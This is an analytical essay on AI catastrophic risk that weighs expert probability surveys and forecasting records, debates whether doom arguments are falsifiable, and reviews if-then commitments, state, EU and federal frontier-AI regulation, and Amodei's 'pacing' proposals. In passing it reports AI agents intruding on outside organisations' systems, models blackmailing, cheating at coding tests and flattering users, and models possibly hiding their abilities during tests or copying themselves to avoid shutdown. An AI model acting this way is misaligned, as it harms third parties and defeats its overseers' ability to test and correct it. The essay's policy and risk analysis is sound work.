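It is better to keep L finite, even if very large, and to count the risk of extinction on both sides. Raising L from 100 to 10,000 lowers the threshold for p from 6.7% to 0.067%, and even many sceptics would put p higher than that. They would then have to argue about e and C. But a large L also magnifies mistakes about e. If the action makes things slightly worse, for example by handing the lead to a careless company, the expected damage is also a hundred times greater.

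If L = 100 stands for the deaths of all 8 billion people alive, a cost of 2 stands for 160 million deaths, which is more than the number of people who die worldwide in two years. To get a threshold as high as 6.7%, an accelerationist who accepted the other numbers would have to believe that slowing AI down would cause that many deaths.

### Estimates of the probability

The most quoted figure comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI takes over at 10% to 20%. In an interview reported by Fortune, he called this a "wild guess". He was more confident that the chance was between 1% and 99%, and he thought nearly all experts could agree on that range. According to Scribner, he used the phrase again on CNN in August 2026. Huang told Ezra Klein the following month that such a figure isn't scientific just because a scientist says it.

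Huang is right that no experiment or calculation produced Hinton's number, but that doesn't justify using zero instead. Anyone who declines to act is acting as if p is below the threshold, whether or not they name a figure, and Huang's own "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 is also a forecast. The rule also doesn't require a precise probability. With the numbers above, it matters only whether p is above or below 6.7%. Hinton's guess is above that, although the wide range he thinks experts agree on includes values on both sides.

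Surveys collect many people's estimates instead of relying on one person's guess. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. They asked in several ways how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". On the main version, which 1,321 people answered, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Even among respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

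These answers depend on the wording. When the researchers asked only about extinction or disempowerment through loss of control, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% when the question covered AI advances in general. The broader question includes the narrower one, so its probability should be at least as high. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap may be chance, but respondents plainly were not working from a careful model. The same survey estimated a 50% chance of machines beating humans at every task by 2047, but of machines being able to do every job only by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, uses this 69-year gap as an example of how framing changes the result. The answers also depend on who is asked. When the organisers of the event at Harvard put a similar question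 to their audience beforehand, the median answer was around 50%.

Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting, but their survey is still good evidence that the worry is common among people who build AI, not just a few campaigners. A repeat in 2024 found much the same. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that over half of the 2024 survey's 1,580 respondents, most of them academics without a company affiliation, gave at least a 10% chance.

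Despite this worry, most researchers did not favour slowing down. Asked in 2023 what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one and 39% a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so wording may explain part of the change, but three years of progress and a summer of incidents could well have changed some researchers' minds.

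The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed a standing panel of AI experts in May and June. The experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their median estimate for 2100 was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For 2030, the estimates were 0.08% and 1%, so Huang's zero for that year is close to their slow-progress estimate. They also gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

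The widest gap appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a 2023 project with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The table applies the rule to these estimates, with e = 0.3 and L = 100.

| Whose estimate | p | p × e × L | Worth a cost of 2? |
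|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical forecasters, 2023 | 0.12% | 0.04 | No |
| Expert panel, slow progress, 2026 | 2% | 0.6 | No |
| AI researchers, median, 2023 | 5% | 1.5 | No |
| Expert panel, rapid progress, 2026 | 10% | 3 | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | 3–6 | Yes |
| AI researchers, mean, 2023 | 16.2% | 4.9 | Yes |
| Concerned forecasters, 2023 | 20% | 6 | Yes |

The rows describe slightly different events, and the panel's catastrophe could be far smaller than extinction, so its L should be lower. Still, reasonable people who accept the same e, L and C can reach opposite conclusions. The researchers' median would justify an action if it cost 1 instead of 2. The sceptics' forecasts would justify only very low-cost precautions, although many of the sceptics considered those forecasts worryingly high.

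### Why concerned and sceptical forecasters disagree

The participants had eight weeks to discuss their disagreement, but their median estimates barely moved. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, even though each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), spent a median of 80 hours on the project. The concerned group, all domain experts, spent a median of 31.

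Both the concerned group and the sceptics gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outdo humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

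The two groups disagreed less about the long term, so much of their dispute is about timing. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would do humanity severe harm, including a collapse in population or well-being.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said they would take such a demonstration seriously, and the concerned group would worry less if years went by without one. But the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

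The study was small, and the organisers picked people because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had referred many of the concerned participants. The medians therefore do not show what experts in general believe. The study does suggest that another argument, however good, will probably not bring the camps together on p, and that any plan that depends on agreement will be delayed for a long time.

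### Is the warning unfalsifiable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) express a sharper version of the sceptics' distrust of long theoretical arguments in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an attack on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded the start-up Mechanize to automate work, and say critics accuse them of destroying the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that present training methods give AIs strange preferences that nobody can predict, and that once such AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues admit that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they do ask for a theory that makes correct predictions about today's weaker systems. They think the book offers no such theory, and that Yudkowsky and Soares explain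 each new finding only after the fact.

The book's online appendix does list evidence, such as models that resorted to blackmail in tests, cheated at coding or flattered their users. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do all of this too, so the list fits "human drives" better than alien ones. They also reject the book's comparison with evolution. Natural selection can shape a brain only indirectly, through genes, but gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts every parameter of a model directly, so they expect the result to be much closer to what the trainers wanted. They see no reason to think engineers will get only one try, because companies can notice and fix problems during the long stretch between a helpless AI and an all-powerful one, as OpenAI did on the way from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

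Readers of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that some dangers may show up only in very capable systems, so their absence today is weak evidence. They also argued that the preferences need not be alien, since a human who became superintelligent could be dangerous enough. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response otherwise hopeful about safety, points out that an unfalsifiable argument can still be right. Its author thinks much depends on a person's starting assumptions and on how far they trust theory over experience.

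If the warnings are untestable, so is the optimistic view. Suppose two people expect AI to become very capable and mostly behave well until it is powerful enough to resist control. One thinks it will then turn on its makers and the other thinks it won't. Their views predict the same observations until that point. The evidence from GPT-1 to GPT-5 comes entirely from models that could not have resisted correction. It supports the view that companies can improve weak models, which few people deny.

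But the symmetry does not justify the book's confidence. Claiming that "everyone dies" requires a much better argument than claiming that everyone might. Barnett and colleagues make a strong case against a p of 95%, but a much weaker one against a p of 7%, which is all the rule requires with the numbers above. They don't offer a figure of their own.

The essay also shows a practical weakness in any warning based on a theory that nothing before the catastrophe could count for or against. No sign can trigger the action, so the warning fails the fourth test. A risk advocate with such a theory can only say "act now", whatever the downsides. An advocate who wants others to wait for evidence before acting has to say what that evidence would look like.

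### Is the forecasting record "horrible"?

Huang told Klein that the doomers' "track record is literally horrible". Some of their predictions did fail badly. In 1999 the young Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology, which he thought could wipe out humanity, would arrive by 2010. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. A decade later, hospitals were still short of radiologists. In 2019 OpenAI, where Dario Amodei was then research director, held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It published the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares also did not foresee language models or how easy it would be to make such capable models friendly.

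Other predictions have held up. Amodei told a podcast in 2017 that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, as Alexander recounts. Nine years later, more than a thousand AI laboratory employees were describing that pressure, which Amodei had added to by founding another competitor. In December 2025 Hinton predicted that AI would keep improving in 2026 and become able to replace many more jobs (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*). AI had improved by the spring, as he predicted. His prediction about jobs is harder to check, because AI may be able to replace workers before employers use it to do so.

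People who worried less about AI risk often did worse at predicting the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores predictions from a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters, who put the risk of extinction from AI well below the AI experts' estimate, gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI then made on four tests, while domain experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. Yudkowsky had publicly put the chance at more than 16%. LeCun said in early 2022 that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

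Forecasters have kept underestimating AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel predicted in spring the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The median predictions were between 3 and 4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes.

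The 2022 tournament's results so far don't show who is right about catastrophe, since someone can forecast mathematics contests correctly and still be wrong about extinction. Only 38 of the 172 questions have known outcomes. On those, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no significant correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

Hyden compares the AI alarm with earlier doomsday predictions that failed, such as the one for 2012 that people read into the Mayan calendar. Those failures are a fair reason to start out doubtful. But a record of human extinction predictions can never include one that came true, because nobody would be left to record it. The source of a prediction also matters, and the AI warnings come from people who build the technology.

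The most relevant new evidence comes from 2026, when, according to Hendrix, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on the systems of outside organisations over several months. This broadly matches what risk advocates had argued since at least 2008, that a capable system with a goal would tend to get around obstacles its makers meant it to respect. The larger prediction remains untested, because the agents did not try to take over the world and nobody has shown that they wanted power for its own sake. But Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, and agents that break out of their limits now meet that standard. The attack on Hugging Face also weakens the case for their confidence in gradual correction, because OpenAI noticed it late and a company cannot fix a problem until it notices it.

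Huang's "horrible" is a fair description of some of the prophecies that gave dates, but not of the forecasts about AI's abilities. Coxon's warning about the end of 2027 is still unresolved, and it will be difficult to score because he did not say what would count as "out of control".

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment supplies what Coxon left out. A company or government states in advance what sign it will look for and what it will do if the sign appears. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until outside testers have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. Several laboratories have adopted such policies since 2023, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, helped popularise the name in 2024.

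The main attraction of a conditional plan is that people who disagree about p can all support it. Someone who puts p at 2%, like the expert panel in the case of slow progress, should refuse to act today if e = 0.3 and L = 100, because acting would save her 0.6 units on average and cost 2. Suppose a test would raise the alarm in 80% of the cases where the danger is real and in 5% of those where it isn't. It would go off about 6.5% of the time, and an alarm should raise her estimate from 2% to about 25%, far above the threshold for acting. A promise to act only after an alarm would save her 0.48 units on average and cost 0.13, so she should make the promise even though she should refuse to act today.

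A sceptic who starts with an estimate of 0.12% would raise it to only about 2% after the same alarm, because most alarms would be false. If the false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 5%, the estimate would rise to nearly 9%, and the sceptic should act as well. It is therefore sensible for sceptics to demand a stricter trigger. One candidate is evidence of an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, which both groups in the adversarial collaboration said would matter to them.

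The calculation assumes that acting after the alarm works as well as acting before it. Yudkowsky would disagree, because he thinks the first unmistakable sign may come too late for a response. In the example, the promise is still worthwhile if the delayed action removes at least 8% of the risk, and useless if it removes none. A model that detects a test might also hide its abilities, so the alarm would not go off when it is most needed.

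Someone also has to judge whether the warning threshold has been crossed. A company that judges its own models has an incentive to decide that the threshold is a little higher, especially if a rival is about to release something better. The promised action also has to be possible when it is needed. Governments can sometimes act quickly, as when the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute notes. Slowing every frontier laboratory at once is much harder, and the employees who signed the July statement wrote that the world did not yet have the tools to do it.

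## Rules for AI companies that risk advocates have proposed

Some of the rules that risk advocates have proposed are already law, which contradicts the claim that they have no proposals. Anthropic and several AI safety groups backed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which came into force in January 2026. The claim that the proposals are too vague takes longer to check. A specific rule makes clear who must do what, which companies it covers, who checks compliance, and what happens to a company that disobeys. SB 53 does well on all four points, but some of the more ambitious proposals don't address the hardest one.

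### Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents

SB 53 sets a compute threshold, covering developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimated figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. Large developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million the year before, must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. They must also tell the state's emergency services office, normally every three months, what risks they see in models that only their own staff use. Every covered developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

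The law is specific but requires little of companies. Each company writes its own plan, and the state can punish it for breaking the plan but not for writing a bad one. Much of the law's effect therefore depends on how officials implement it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI rules elsewhere in the country and abroad.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety plans of this kind.

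The European Union sets a lower threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act's duties are binding, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to fulfil them. A company that signs the code must assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also decide in advance how much risk it will accept, report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market, and normally bring in outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, far more than California's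 $1 million.

None of these rules clearly covers an incident like the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's duty to report such an attack would therefore depend on the second category. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June, did not require actual harm, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but it left out deception.

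In Europe, the duty to report depends on how the AI Act defines a serious incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a site that hosts software packages, and has not said whether it reported its June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI attributes this at least partly to legal uncertainty. These laws set clear deadlines, but a company can avoid them by deciding that nothing reportable has happened.

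### Outside testing with the power to block a release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Dario Amodei explains why Anthropic had asked for so little regulation until then. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have made companies guard against the wrong ones. He had seen the same problem in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. A fixed list of requirements, he says, can easily lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that hardly matter. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, which would at least produce evidence.

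By June he thought there was enough evidence for binding rules. He proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, which need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration before they can carry passengers. Outside assessors would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. The assessors could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

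Amodei also wanted limits on this power. Officials could block a model only for those four dangers, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. In the framework published alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) adds that obeying the law should not make a company immune to lawsuits.

This is a fairly complete proposal, but it does not define an unacceptable risk. The FAA can draw on decades of crash investigations, and engineers can calculate how much load a wing will bear, but nobody can similarly calculate the chance that a model escapes its operators' control. Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, supports the power to block. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks officials will have to make disputed judgements because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still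 prefers that to letting companies weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

The charge of vagueness applies more to OpenAI's blueprint, published eight days before Anthropic's framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the blueprint gives far more detail on preemption, a federal bar on state rules, than on how to define the thresholds, measure the risks or set up the institutions that would assess them.

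Amodei's June plan also had a gap, because it covered releases but not models still in testing, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which rival chief executives endorsed on 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed putting outsiders inside AI laboratories. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own next generation. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

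In 2023, he saw little sense in slowing down because he did not know what researchers would do with the extra time. He compares aligning the models of that period to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are capable enough to reveal how things go wrong, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei proposed that each frontier company accept embedded evaluators. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes it hard for competitors to cooperate. Finally, he proposed that democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's.

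He gave no speed limit in the second step, so in September it was fair to complain that "pacing" was too vague. The first step was more concrete. The evaluators, who might come from METR, would check that a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this at once. In a reply that the blogger Manton Reece quotes in *Pacing the Frontier*, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

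OpenAI's models shared a message board for months before the company noticed. An embedded evaluator might have noticed sooner. But noticing a danger does not give anyone the power to stop it, which was one of the objections Dave Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University, raised within days. Amodei had pointed to the precedent of supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that those supervisors matter only because the government requires banks to accept them and can impose heavy fines.

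Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn as much, he argues, the money will come from people with a stake in Anthropic, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

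Enron is a better example of the problem with auditors depending on their clients for money than of the lack of a law requiring audits. American law already required listed companies to have outside audits, but Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was too close to a client that also paid it for consulting. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors and restricting the other services they could sell to companies they audited. A law that forces AI laboratories to accept evaluators would therefore be incomplete unless someone other than the laboratory chose the evaluators, or at least inspected their work.

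Karpf's larger objection is that companies should not set the pace. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, and that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he says the proposals have the "vague shape of a good idea" but the details don't work. This criticism is partly unfair, because the September essay also asks governments to make evaluators compulsory for Anthropic's competitors. Still, Anthropic could revise or drop a voluntary commitment whenever it became inconvenient.

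Many risk advocates agree with Karpf. On 16 September, the day before his article appeared, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), one of the signatories, the coalition asked for safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies, with mandatory independent audits. So Karpf's criticism applies more to one executive's plan than to the movement as a whole.

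### Why companies don't simply slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic are each free to slow down alone, as David Sacks dared them to, but one company's restraint may achieve very little.

Suppose each of five AI companies has a 2% chance of causing a disaster this year if it races and a 1% chance if it takes more care. If all five race, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%. That chance falls to 8.7% if one company takes care while the others race, and to 4.9% if all five take care. A company that takes care alone takes on the full disadvantage of its own delay and removes about a tenth of the risk, while a rule that covered all five would remove about half.

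Restraint can even backfire. If customers and investors move to the other four laboratories, and the extra money raises each one's chance of causing a disaster from 2% to 2.3%, the total risk comes to 9.8%, slightly worse than if nobody had slowed down. The numbers are invented, but they show why someone can sincerely want a slowdown and still ask for a law. Amodei makes the same point in a passage quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026): "all it takes is the defection of one company".

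Sacks still has a point, because a lab's willingness to slow down is evidence of how seriously it takes its own warnings. By the end of November, Anthropic had done some of what he asked. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

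Parekh adds that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning of trading proves little, but it suggests that a company can announce a modest delay without losing investors. However, Karpf had complained in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock-market listing. The listing went ahead within weeks, which supports his complaint.

### The November principles

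Amodei filled in more of his plan on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or licensed outside organisation tests frontier models, and the government can block their training and internal use as well as their release.
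3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly employee-like access.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
5. The government limits how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would cover models that no customer has used, which his June plan did not. The third would make Anthropic's voluntary promise mandatory for all AI companies. That is most of what Karpf wanted, though he might still object that an AI executive drafted the rule.

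The fourth principle was new. Amodei considers recursive self-improvement dangerous when no human takes part in it or understands it. He does not want to forbid AI companies from using models to write code and make chips run more efficiently, which they have done for years. He suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future models, and that a qualified agency be able to extend the wait. Anthropic has started with 14 days, which it may lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It can still use the model for safety and security work during that time.

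Lifland and his colleagues used their own model of AI progress to estimate how much time such waits would gain. They generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would start in January 2027 and cover every improvement, however small. In their median result, this wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay in training its next model would gain only two or three days, because research goes on in the meantime. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain. They suggest that the proposal would gain some time, but far less than the extra year or two for researchers that Amodei had hoped for in September.

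The wording could also weaken the speed limit. It would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none significant on its own. A law would need either a test for "significantly" or an agency with the authority to decide which models qualify.

The fifth principle is even vaguer. As Parekh summarises it, the government would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that crossed them without matching gains in safety and security. This is structured like an if-then commitment but has no numbers. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. His cap would be easier to check, because an inspector can count chips but cannot yet measure how well aligned a model is.

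Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the whole approach falls short. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause. But he disputes the assumption behind the principles, which Amodei rests on the claim that people can make the risks of AI "very small" with the right choices. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that Amodei has to assert it because he could not otherwise justify running Anthropic. The company hopes to set off a "race to the top" in which its rivals copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate" and points out that the company's success also draws competitors into the race to build superintelligence.

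Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, much longer than the American lead over China, so rules for American companies cannot be enough without an international agreement.

The principles may still be a good idea even if Mowshowitz and Lifland are both right. They dispute e, the decision rule's term for the share of the risk that an action removes. With a 10% chance of catastrophe and a loss of 100 units, a requirement that removes only 5% of the risk still prevents an average loss of 0.5 units, and a waiting period might well cost less than that. The danger, which is hard to quantify, is that politicians pass a weak law and then consider the problem solved.

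### The suspicion of regulatory capture

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, that the laboratories want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, does not fit SB 53 well. A start-up that has never trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has no duties as a frontier developer, and a developer with revenue below $500 million is exempt from the heavier duties. Requiring a licence for each model would protect the leaders more, because they already have the lawyers and testers that a newcomer would have to hire.

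Some critics call the warnings themselves a corporate plot. Alexander answers with evidence about what the people involved believed before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he was debating the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as experts without ties to a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google until 2023.

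This evidence makes it very hard to believe that the fear is an act, but sincere people can also shape rules to suit themselves. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists supported American laws against Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. An AI company can have both kinds of motive at once, so Alexander's evidence about beliefs cannot rule out capture.

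The suspicion gained better support in October, when Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress, and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is today. He thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its stated concern for safety.

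If Hashim is right, Anthropic was trying to shape the rules, but not in the way Sacks described, because it was asking for looser rules than legislators had proposed. A company that wanted to crush its rivals would ask for tighter ones. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly called for a law that could block both training and release. Anthropic's lobbying when Congress debates bills in 2027 will be better evidence of its motives than either document.

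### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in who would test the models and how much they would require of companies.

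| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before each release | Government-set safety standards |
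| Limit on the pace of progress | None | None | The regulator can impose one |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and least prescriptive of the three. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the original in July, with three sponsors from each party. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that this version would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models. Trahan's revision no longer stops states from going further, but Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined it. Because the bill sets no binding standards, officials would have to argue case by case that a particular model was too dangerous, and companies would struggle to know in advance what would satisfy them.

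Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, even though Trump calls the danger a hoax. Licensing is the clearest of the three rules to follow, since a company cannot release a model without permission. But a system that licenses releases has the same gap as Amodei's June plan.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November in Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before staff used them and again before release. This would largely answer Karpf's question about who pays. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. For example,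 if an AI agent broke into another company's systems during a test without being told to, that company could hold the developer responsible.

The draft is also the first to directly address the pace of AI development. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

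The draft names no maximum rate, which critics could object to, but legislators often leave such figures to an agency, and a number that Congress fixed in 2027 might be useless by 2028. The more serious worry is who would use these powers. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose head the president can fire at will. An administration could set very loose limits, or none, if it thought the danger was imaginary, or harsh ones if it disliked a particular company. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for blocking models because of that second risk.

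None of the three is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass. Even if the president signed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the act became law in March 2027, most of it would not apply until September 2028. Amodei has warned of agents that could take over the internet sometime between March and September 2027.

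## Proposals to slow or halt AI worldwide

Any law that Congress passes in 2027 will bind American companies but not Chinese ones. For this reason, Lifland thinks such rules cannot be enough, and David Shapiro thinks nobody could carry out a pause. Shapiro's objection is the most serious one to a worldwide halt, and it can be tested against the detailed plans that some risk advocates have written for a halt or slowdown.

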